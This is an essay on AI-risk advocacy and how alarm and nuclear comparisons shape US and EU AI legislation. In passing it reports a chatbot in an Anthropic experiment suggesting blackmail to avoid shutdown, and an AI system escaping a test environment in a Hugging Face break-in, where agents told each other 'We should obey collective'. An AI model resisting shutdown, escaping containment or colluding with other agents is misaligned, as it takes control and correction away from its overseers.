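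In 2023 Weiss-Blatt, an early critic of message testing, feared that it would push the idea of extinction into the mainstream. But by 2026 the advice to campaigners from the largest tests was to talk about something other than extinction.

### Paid videos

Some groups now pay other people to warn about the dangers of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. One of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

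The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, has funded 30 media projects. It plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that time concerned AI's effects on society. That could include catastrophe or automation at work, and one fellow mostly covers jobs.

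Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about a video that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. There was no control group, and YouTube may have started recommending the video for other reasons. But a creator who sees such a jump will probably choose the more violent word next time.

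A video's view count doesn't measure how many people it persuaded. Even the presenters may have doubts. Hank Green, whose channel ran the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

### The technopanic argument

Critics use the word technopanic for public and political alarm about a technology that exceeds the evidence. The fullest version of the charge against AI warnings is Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. Weiss-Blatt is a former visiting research fellow at the University of Southern California. Adam Thierer is a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, and Taylor Barkley is director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. Their argument has four premises:

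1. Extreme rhetoric about AI, including fear appeals and exaggerated threats, has become common.
2. The news media spread it, because frightening stories attract readers.
3. Frightened policymakers propose and adopt stringent rules.
4. Stringent rules stifle useful technology.

They conclude that the rhetoric has a downside and that policymakers should insist on sober analysis. They don't claim that AI is harmless, and they accept that many of its critics are levelheaded.

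They have plenty of examples for the first premise. In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on large training runs. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", after the war in the *Dune* novels that destroys nearly all thinking machines. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that panic was necessary. But the collection also includes a remark by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that superintelligence would probably kill us through competence and badly chosen goals, not because it had become evil or conscious. This claim is frightening, but it corrects the picture people get from *The Terminator*.

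There is good evidence that frightening coverage of AI attracts readers. An editor at *The Guardian* said that a collection of worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one of best cases. A *Financial Times* column about "God-like AI" was the paper's most-read story on the day it appeared.

The third premise is the weakest. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the rise in US AI bills from over 90 by midsummer 2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024. But legislators would have written many AI bills after ChatGPT's release even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the total doesn't separate bills about catastrophe from bills about fake videos or hiring software. The fourth premise has to be argued rule by rule, because only some rules stifle useful technology.

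The advocates' most important reply is that a warning isn't false just because it frightens people. Anyone who calls a warning a technopanic must first show that the alarm exceeds the evidence. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list four signs of panic in writing: quasi-religious language, references to dystopian films, demands for sweeping controls and no mention of trade-offs. A piece could show all four and still be right about the danger. The last sign is the most useful to readers, because a writer who ignores the drawbacks of a ban has left out part of the case.

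Advocates also say their warnings are sincere. Fortune reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Slower development could cost the signatories money. Others have left well-paid jobs over the issue.

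It is harder to establish that everyone who signs a letter is sincere. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories of the 2023 pause letter, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of it. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. A long list of names can therefore exaggerate how many experts fear extinction. The Center for AI Safety's statement, published two months later, is less open to this objection because its only sentence is about extinction.

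Weiss-Blatt also objects to the money behind the warnings. In Techdirt's *2023*, she wrote that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. This funding helps explain why the public hears the warnings so often, but it is no more a reason to disbelieve them than the technology industry's lobbying budget is a reason to disbelieve in the benefits of AI. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Weiss-Blatt attacked a documentary for presenting Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if their views deserved equal weight.

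### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Another group of critics thinks that extinction warnings lead to too little regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making. He starts with tobacco executives, who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have a new strategy, which is to talk up a future danger so large that present harms such as discrimination look small, and then present themselves as the only people able to control it.

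His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission did not mention the collapse of society in its documents on AI risk. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

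The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish anyone's motive, and Kayser-Bril himself hedges on motive with "perhaps" and "more likely". The Center for AI Safety published the May 2023 statement, though he describes it as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, as did many academics with no AI product to sell.

An executive can sincerely fear that AI could cause human extinction and still benefit when customers and investors hear that the company's product is immensely powerful. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call this "AI Panic Marketing" and quote the Google researcher François Chollet's remark that making people fear your work is a good way to make them think it is powerful.

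By 2026 much of the industry was acting as though talk of extinction hurt it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump attack AI safety advocates as "doomers" who impede American progress. The funds also accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which got early investment from some of the same donors. Anthropic might therefore gain from the warnings while its rivals lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but saw a risk that many were too friendly with the companies to propose measures that would really hurt them.

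Extinction headlines did not lower concern about present harms in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which counts against Kayser-Bril's claim about distraction for ordinary readers. The claim is more plausible for governments. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised policymakers over AI safety just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

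According to the technopanic argument, talk of extinction frightens legislators into harsh rules, while Kayser-Bril argues that it lulls them into accepting voluntary ones. They can't both be right about the same law, but each could be right about a different government or year.

### If the warnings prove wrong

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. In the fable, the boy's false alarms do him no harm until a real wolf comes and nobody believes him. A warning about AI that turned out to be wrong could likewise make people disbelieve later warnings. If governments had acted on it, people would also have gone without whatever the restrictions prevented, such as new medicines.

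How much credibility a warning should lose depends on how confident it was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right and that there is no danger at all. The forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and ten years pass safely. The probability that the forecaster was right is now:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

That is barely lower than before. If the forecaster had said 90%, the same calculation would give 0.09. Real audiences are less careful and may remember only that someone predicted doom, so even a cautious forecaster could lose their trust.

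Some advocates take a larger risk of being proved wrong by putting dates on their warnings. According to Techdirt, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, did not expect humanity to survive the century and was unsure whether it would survive the decade. Other warnings have no date, so the passage of time can't disprove them. This protects the speaker but gives listeners a fair reason for suspicion. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so it is much too early to call his warning a false alarm.

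A warning can look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people remember the episode as a panic. If AI companies prevent an AI takeover through careful work, the public may well conclude that the warnings about it were false.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave advocates a partial answer to their critics. They had warned for years that an AI system might escape a test environment and act against its makers' wishes, as one did in this case. The system didn't try to kill anyone, so the incident supports their claims about control much more than their claims about extinction.

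### The attack at Sam Altman's home

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Industry figures, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using a Substack account with the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote.

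These facts are consistent with Lehane's explanation but don't establish it. An account in someone's name may not be theirs, and a person can write about a book without acting on it. The Inquirer's report gives no motive, and Lehane works for a company that the book's argument threatens. Nothing in the report connects the attack with a particular metaphor, such as Skynet or nuclear war.

The charge that such rhetoric invites violence predates the attack. In 2024, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complained that some writing about AI showed sympathy for violent action, citing among other examples Hoel's suggestion that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted governments to enforce a treaty, by force if necessary, not private citizens to attack companies. An angry reader might miss this distinction, which is a good reason for advocates to state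 it plainly and to condemn attacks on people.

Experiments can't settle whether frightening messages cause violence, because researchers compare the average answers of hundreds or thousands of people. A message that drove one reader in ten million to violence would have no visible effect on the average.

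## How lawmakers use these comparisons, and whether they change bills

Since 2023, American politicians have compared AI with the atom bomb, the Chernobyl disaster, a pandemic and a car speeding towards a cliff. Some of their bills also borrow from nuclear law. Proponents of the technopanic argument claim that frightening talk pushes policymakers into harsh rules. But a senator can also choose a restriction before looking for a vivid comparison, so judging whether a comparison influenced a bill requires knowing which came first as well as what was said.

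### The printing press or the atom bomb

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or "more like the atom bomb". Blumenthal read out an old warning of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Most voters would probably also think of unemployment before extinction.

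The senators also discussed regulating AI through an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*. That agency licenses power stations, so the idea likens AI to nuclear power, a milder comparison than the atomic bomb, which Hawley had mentioned.

Congress has been less receptive to comparisons with killer machines from films. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, told the New York Times in 2023 that he spent a lot of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from "evil robots with red lasers coming out of their eyes", which suggests that some of them did picture such robots. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues proposed the bill closest to the plot of *The Terminator*. It would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch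 by an autonomous AI system without meaningful human control. The bill targeted only this use of AI and would have left general-purpose systems alone.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's two plans

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

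Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced systems and estimate how likely they are to cause harm. Developers would have to take part and hand over internal materials such as code and training data. The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), regardless of what they can do.

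The Department of Energy runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employs many people who know how to test complicated systems. That would be reason enough to choose it even if it didn't also look after America's nuclear weapons, so the choice doesn't show that the senators had the atom bomb in mind. The same two senators had also moved from licences to compulsory testing, although neither had come to see AI as less like a bomb.

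### Sanders and Casar's ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has gone much further. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building new AI data centres until Congress passes strong safeguards. In September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

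The Act has two main parts, a permanent ban and a temporary pause. Stan (2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*) reports that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

An earlier official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A good chatbot arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks already, but beating them at most tasks is harder.

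The ban also covers systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The pause would apply to systems trained on at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

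| Proposal | What it would do | What it covers | Resemblance to nuclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023) | Require a licence | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Licensing body, as for power stations |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Require developers to take part in federal tests | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Run by the department that maintains nuclear weapons |
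| Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Halt construction until Congress passes safeguards | Data centres, whatever models they run | Export limits on advanced chips |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ban (2026) | Forbid development and deployment | Superintelligence, or any of six listed traits | Prison terms, and a search for international agreements |
| The same Act, pause (2026) | Stop work until a new department has rules, then require approval | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Approval in advance, as for power stations |

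The sponsors make an explicit comparison only for the prison terms. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, proposed up to 20 years and called this similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The other resemblances in the table are real, but a drafter could have arrived at them without considering nuclear law, since drug companies also need approval before they sell a product and banks need charters.

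Journalists strengthened the nuclear comparison, as headline writers had done with the extinction statement in 2023. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* said Sanders wanted superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium", applying a remark about sentencing to the technology itself.

Britain had a bill with the same aim by early September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control.

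### Would it ban today's AI?

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the Act would outlaw systems already in use, because it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of a list of traits. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors announced the Act, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' own description, the leading companies already have systems that the Act would ban.

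Schlangen also points out that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A developer who didn't intend to build a system with a listed trait could still go to prison for ignoring the risk.

Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. This is the closest any sponsor has come to answering the objection, but he said it two months before Schlangen's article and was talking about the pause. A small system for reading X-rays would probably fall below the computing threshold and have none of the traits. The objection, though, is about the large general-purpose models that millions of people use, and for them it looks right. Nearly any chatbot can deceive someone, and a model that writes good software can help with AI research. The pause would cover many of the same models, since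 by outside estimates even GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations to train.

According to the September press release, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to keep its model by removing them. But a bill that forbids possessing such a model leaves little time to do this, and nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming.

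The six traits are meant to be an AI equivalent of bomb-grade uranium, which peaceful users don't need. But most of the traits are abilities that ordinary customers pay for, or side effects of those abilities.

By November Casar was discussing a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it would be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. That bill would need more careful drafting than the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

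### Cliffs, food trucks and a national emergency

Sanders used different comparisons for different purposes. Common Dreams reported that his August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" and "almost like a doomsday device". When he introduced the bill, he told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

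That last comparison is literal, but the disasters it names differ enormously in scale. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months and perhaps thousands more through cancer, while Covid-19 killed millions. Both fall far short of the destruction of humanity, which the bill's definition includes. If Chernobyl were the right measure of the danger, strict safety rules would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, since most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors after 1986.

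In a written statement the same day, Sanders said that people who are "racing towards a cliff" don't just ease off the accelerator but hit the brakes. Unlike a tidal wave, a car has a driver who can stop it, so this metaphor both frightens people and suggests a remedy. It also uses the favourite image of the bill's opponents, a race. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. Braking would mean losing the race Trump described, but Sanders presented it as the way to avoid disaster. They disagree about where AI development leads, and neither metaphor is evidence about that.

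Sanders spoke again on the Senate floor on 2 December and called AI a "national emergency". The phrase had no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he compared AI companies with a toy manufacturer whose product injures children and a restaurant whose food makes customers ill, so the speech did not depend on comparisons with bombs or storms. He said that states would shut the restaurant down, yet Congress allows companies to release, "without even the most basic safeguards", a product that experts warn could wipe out humanity. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) also quotes the phrase about safeguards. Casar had made a similar point in September when he said that AI is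 less regulated than the average food truck.

Comparisons to toys and food trucks are much less frightening than comparisons to doomsday devices, but they may be better at making a law seem normal. People know that inspectors check kitchens, and most think this works, so the comparison raises what fear appeal research calls perceived efficacy. It doesn't support a ban on superintelligence very well, though, because a city closes restaurants that have poisoned people or failed an inspection, not restaurants that might one day become dangerous. Weapons law is a closer precedent for prohibiting something before it has done any harm.

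Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is an argument for precaution, which people can find convincing without a metaphor.

### Politicians who reject the images

Trump objects more to control of AI than to frightening language about it. In the same week as his speech about winning, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He also wants to rename it "superintelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage spreads, voters may think a ban on superintelligence means a ban on all AI, which would help the bill's opponents whether or not Trump intends it.

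At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance rejected the whole tone of the debate, saying that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Obernolte's complaint about robots with laser eyes was only that his colleagues were worrying about the wrong dangers. He was not saying that AI is safe, and someone who fears a takeover by software could agree with him about the robots.

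People who share the fear can still reject the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Frightened voters

A frightening comparison could affect a law in at least three ways. It could frighten voters, who then pressure their representatives. It could persuade lawmakers directly in a meeting. Or it could point lawmakers to an existing law to copy.

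Sanders says voters are demanding action. In his December speech he cited the November midterm elections, in which voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres, and called the result "an unmistakable message". The votes clearly showed opposition to data centres, but people object to those because of electricity bills, water and noise, and a voter who opposes one may have no opinion about superintelligence. Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But people who answer "moderate", or "somewhat concerned" in other polls, may not be very worried.

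Public alarm has been high before without producing a law. In an April 2023 YouGov poll reported by Reason, almost 70% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll dated 16 May, the day of Altman's testimony, 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. More than three years later, Congress had still done little to restrain the industry, according to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti also wrote that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass.

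Some of the influence may also run from politicians to voters. In September, Sanders said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He would not need to say this if he could see that voters were already preoccupied with superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) concluded that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy, and by December he was building a political strategy around human survival (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). It is hard to tell whether politicians are responding to voters' fear or acting on fear they expect to find or hope to create.

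### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best measurements of how policymakers' own views changed come from *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships, with 524 responding in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
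|---|---|---|
| Think AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points in about a year, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Officials also became much more pessimistic about AI. These changes are what one would expect if warnings had frightened officials into supporting rules.

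The change between the survey's two waves is also what one would expect if respondents had tried ChatGPT. The first wave came before ChatGPT's release. The second came after it, as well as after GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause, and in the same weeks as Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. Two measurements can't separate the effects of so many events, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. The survey also didn't vary how AI was described, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a metaphor.

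The officials' other answers suggest that takeover was not their main worry. Most expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and 48% expected AI to reduce local jobs, while 17% expected an increase. They most supported stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining (76%). Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about what AI would do but disagreed about policy, which is a reason to doubt that making someone more afraid will reliably change which laws they support.

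State laws addressed the same everyday concerns. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and that 14 became law. These covered issues such as police use of AI, profiling and fake videos in political advertising. A law about fake campaign videos is more obviously a response to those videos than to talk of extinction, although critics have cited the rising number of bills as evidence that such talk frightens legislators.

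### Meetings with lawmakers

Advocates can appeal to lawmakers directly, without going through voters. ControlAI, the British nonprofit that also pays for videos about AI risk, says it has briefed more than 140 lawmakers on the danger. In September 2026, on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, its head called on governments to prohibit superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

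The number of meetings is good evidence that ControlAI has access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show what those lawmakers thought beforehand. Those who agree to a briefing on AI risk are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI also has a reason to present its work as effective. Even if every lawmaker was persuaded, the cause might have been the evidence, the personal attention or the fact that colleagues had already signed up, rather than a comparison with nuclear war.

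An advocacy group could test whether its meetings change lawmakers' views by meeting lawmakers in random order and comparing the views of those it has met with the views of those still waiting. To test the comparison itself, it could use a nuclear example in half the meetings and an equally serious plain description in the rest. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a test with 140 lawmakers would detect only a fairly large effect.

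The role of experts is better documented for Sanders. He brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, May 2026), he said they had warned him that the world was "woefully unprepared" for the threats from uncontrolled AI development. He also called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. The warning he passed on was alarming, but it used no nuclear or disaster metaphors.

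### Borrowed laws

Of the ways these comparisons could affect bills, borrowing is the easiest to demonstrate because it appears in what sponsors write. In one clear case, sponsors compared prison terms for building superintelligence with those for building nuclear weapons. But this shows only that they used nuclear law to explain the penalty, and they might have chosen 20 years anyway.

Matthijs Maas, who reviewed the analogies people use for AI, gives a historical example of a metaphor that may have changed more than a penalty. As The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains, the US military's use of the word "cyberspace" made the internet sound like another place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas contends that this helped to justify the military's role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. His account is plausible, but foreign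 hackers were attacking American networks regardless of the word the military used, and generals might have wanted a cyber command anyway.

Maas expects regulators to think of AI as a "product", which would bring it under existing safety law. He warns that this could draw attention away from dangers that arise during development. The toy and restaurant comparisons Sanders used to promote his bill in December carry the same risk. The bill avoids it by covering development as well as release, so it doesn't follow those comparisons.

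Lawmakers can also propose remedies similar to nuclear arms control without comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In September, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" in a statement about public concern and AI risk. Inspections are central to nuclear arms control, but any government that didn't trust another's promises would ask for them too.

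### The same warning in Brussels

Ursula von der Leyen's record as president of the European Commission is evidence against the idea that the nuclear comparison leads to strict laws. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules in the same speech. Kayser-Bril writes that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology.

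Kayser-Bril thinks the warning helped cause this by distracting from present harms. He suggests that politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias, and that executives relied more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. His evidence for a causal link is no better than the evidence that such warnings produce strict laws. A Commission president worried about Europe's economy might have wanted a weaker AI Act even if no one had warned of extinction.

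The AI Act is also hard to place on either side. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before the warnings of 2023, but the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024 puts extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. A model is presumed to belong in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. The Act requires companies that exceed this threshold to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, whereas the American bill would require them to stop.

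### Other explanations for the bills

There is little evidence that disaster metaphors changed what lawmakers proposed to restrict. Sanders, for example, made his demands before his most striking use of a nuclear comparison. He opened a Senate speech in February 2026 by describing AI as the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). He called for a halt to data centres in March and a treaty against superintelligence in May, and quoted the CIA head's remark about "digital nuclear weapons" in August. He may have encountered nuclear comparisons earlier, however, since the 2023 statement was famous.

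The wording of the March bill suggests that petitions for specific policies shaped the September bill more than the comparison with nuclear war did. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published a draft whose opening findings quote two of these petitions at length. The 2023 open letter called on companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. A later statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The two main parts of the September bill are a pause and a prohibition, whereas the sentence that compared AI with nuclear war proposed no particular law.

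The findings contain some frightening language. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes a question from the open letter about whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that could eventually outnumber and replace people. But the question describes a takeover literally, without comparing AI to a bomb or a storm.

Sanders and Casar went further than the experts by making their bill's ban permanent. Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories wanted a prohibition that could end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. Weapons treaties are usually meant to be permanent too, so the nuclear comparison might have had some influence, but a politician may simply find a permanent ban easier to explain than one that depends on scientific consensus.

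Incidents explain the bill's timing better than its content. In their September press release, the sponsors described the Hugging Face break-in and quoted messages that the AI agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective". They did not mention Skynet. Common Dreams described the bill as a response to these security failures. Sanders already wanted a treaty in May, so the July break-in can't have given him the idea of a ban, but it may have persuaded him that it was time for an American one. In the press release, the sponsors also held companies to their own promises to stop development if their systems became unsafe, and those promises are another source for the pause.

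Industry lobbying could explain why bills fail. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sen. Bernie Sanders blames Congress's inaction on more than $185 million of spending by AI companies. That can't be the whole explanation, because some lawmakers sincerely think restrictions would give China the lead. But lobbying makes it harder to measure the effect of a frightening comparison by the laws that pass, since the comparison might persuade many legislators even if money or party discipline stopped the bill.

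Sanders's older concerns are jobs and children. In December 2025, he warned on CNN about workers whose jobs AI may eliminate and about young people who turn to it rather than to other people for emotional support, according to The Washington Times (2025). Those concerns alone could have led him to much of his programme. The first half of the bill's definition of superintelligence describes a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, which would threaten nearly everyone's job even if it never disobeyed an order. Only the second half, about systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, requires a fear of takeover. Sanders had also stated that fear plainly, writing in his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that a super-intelligent AI "could replace humans in controlling the planet".
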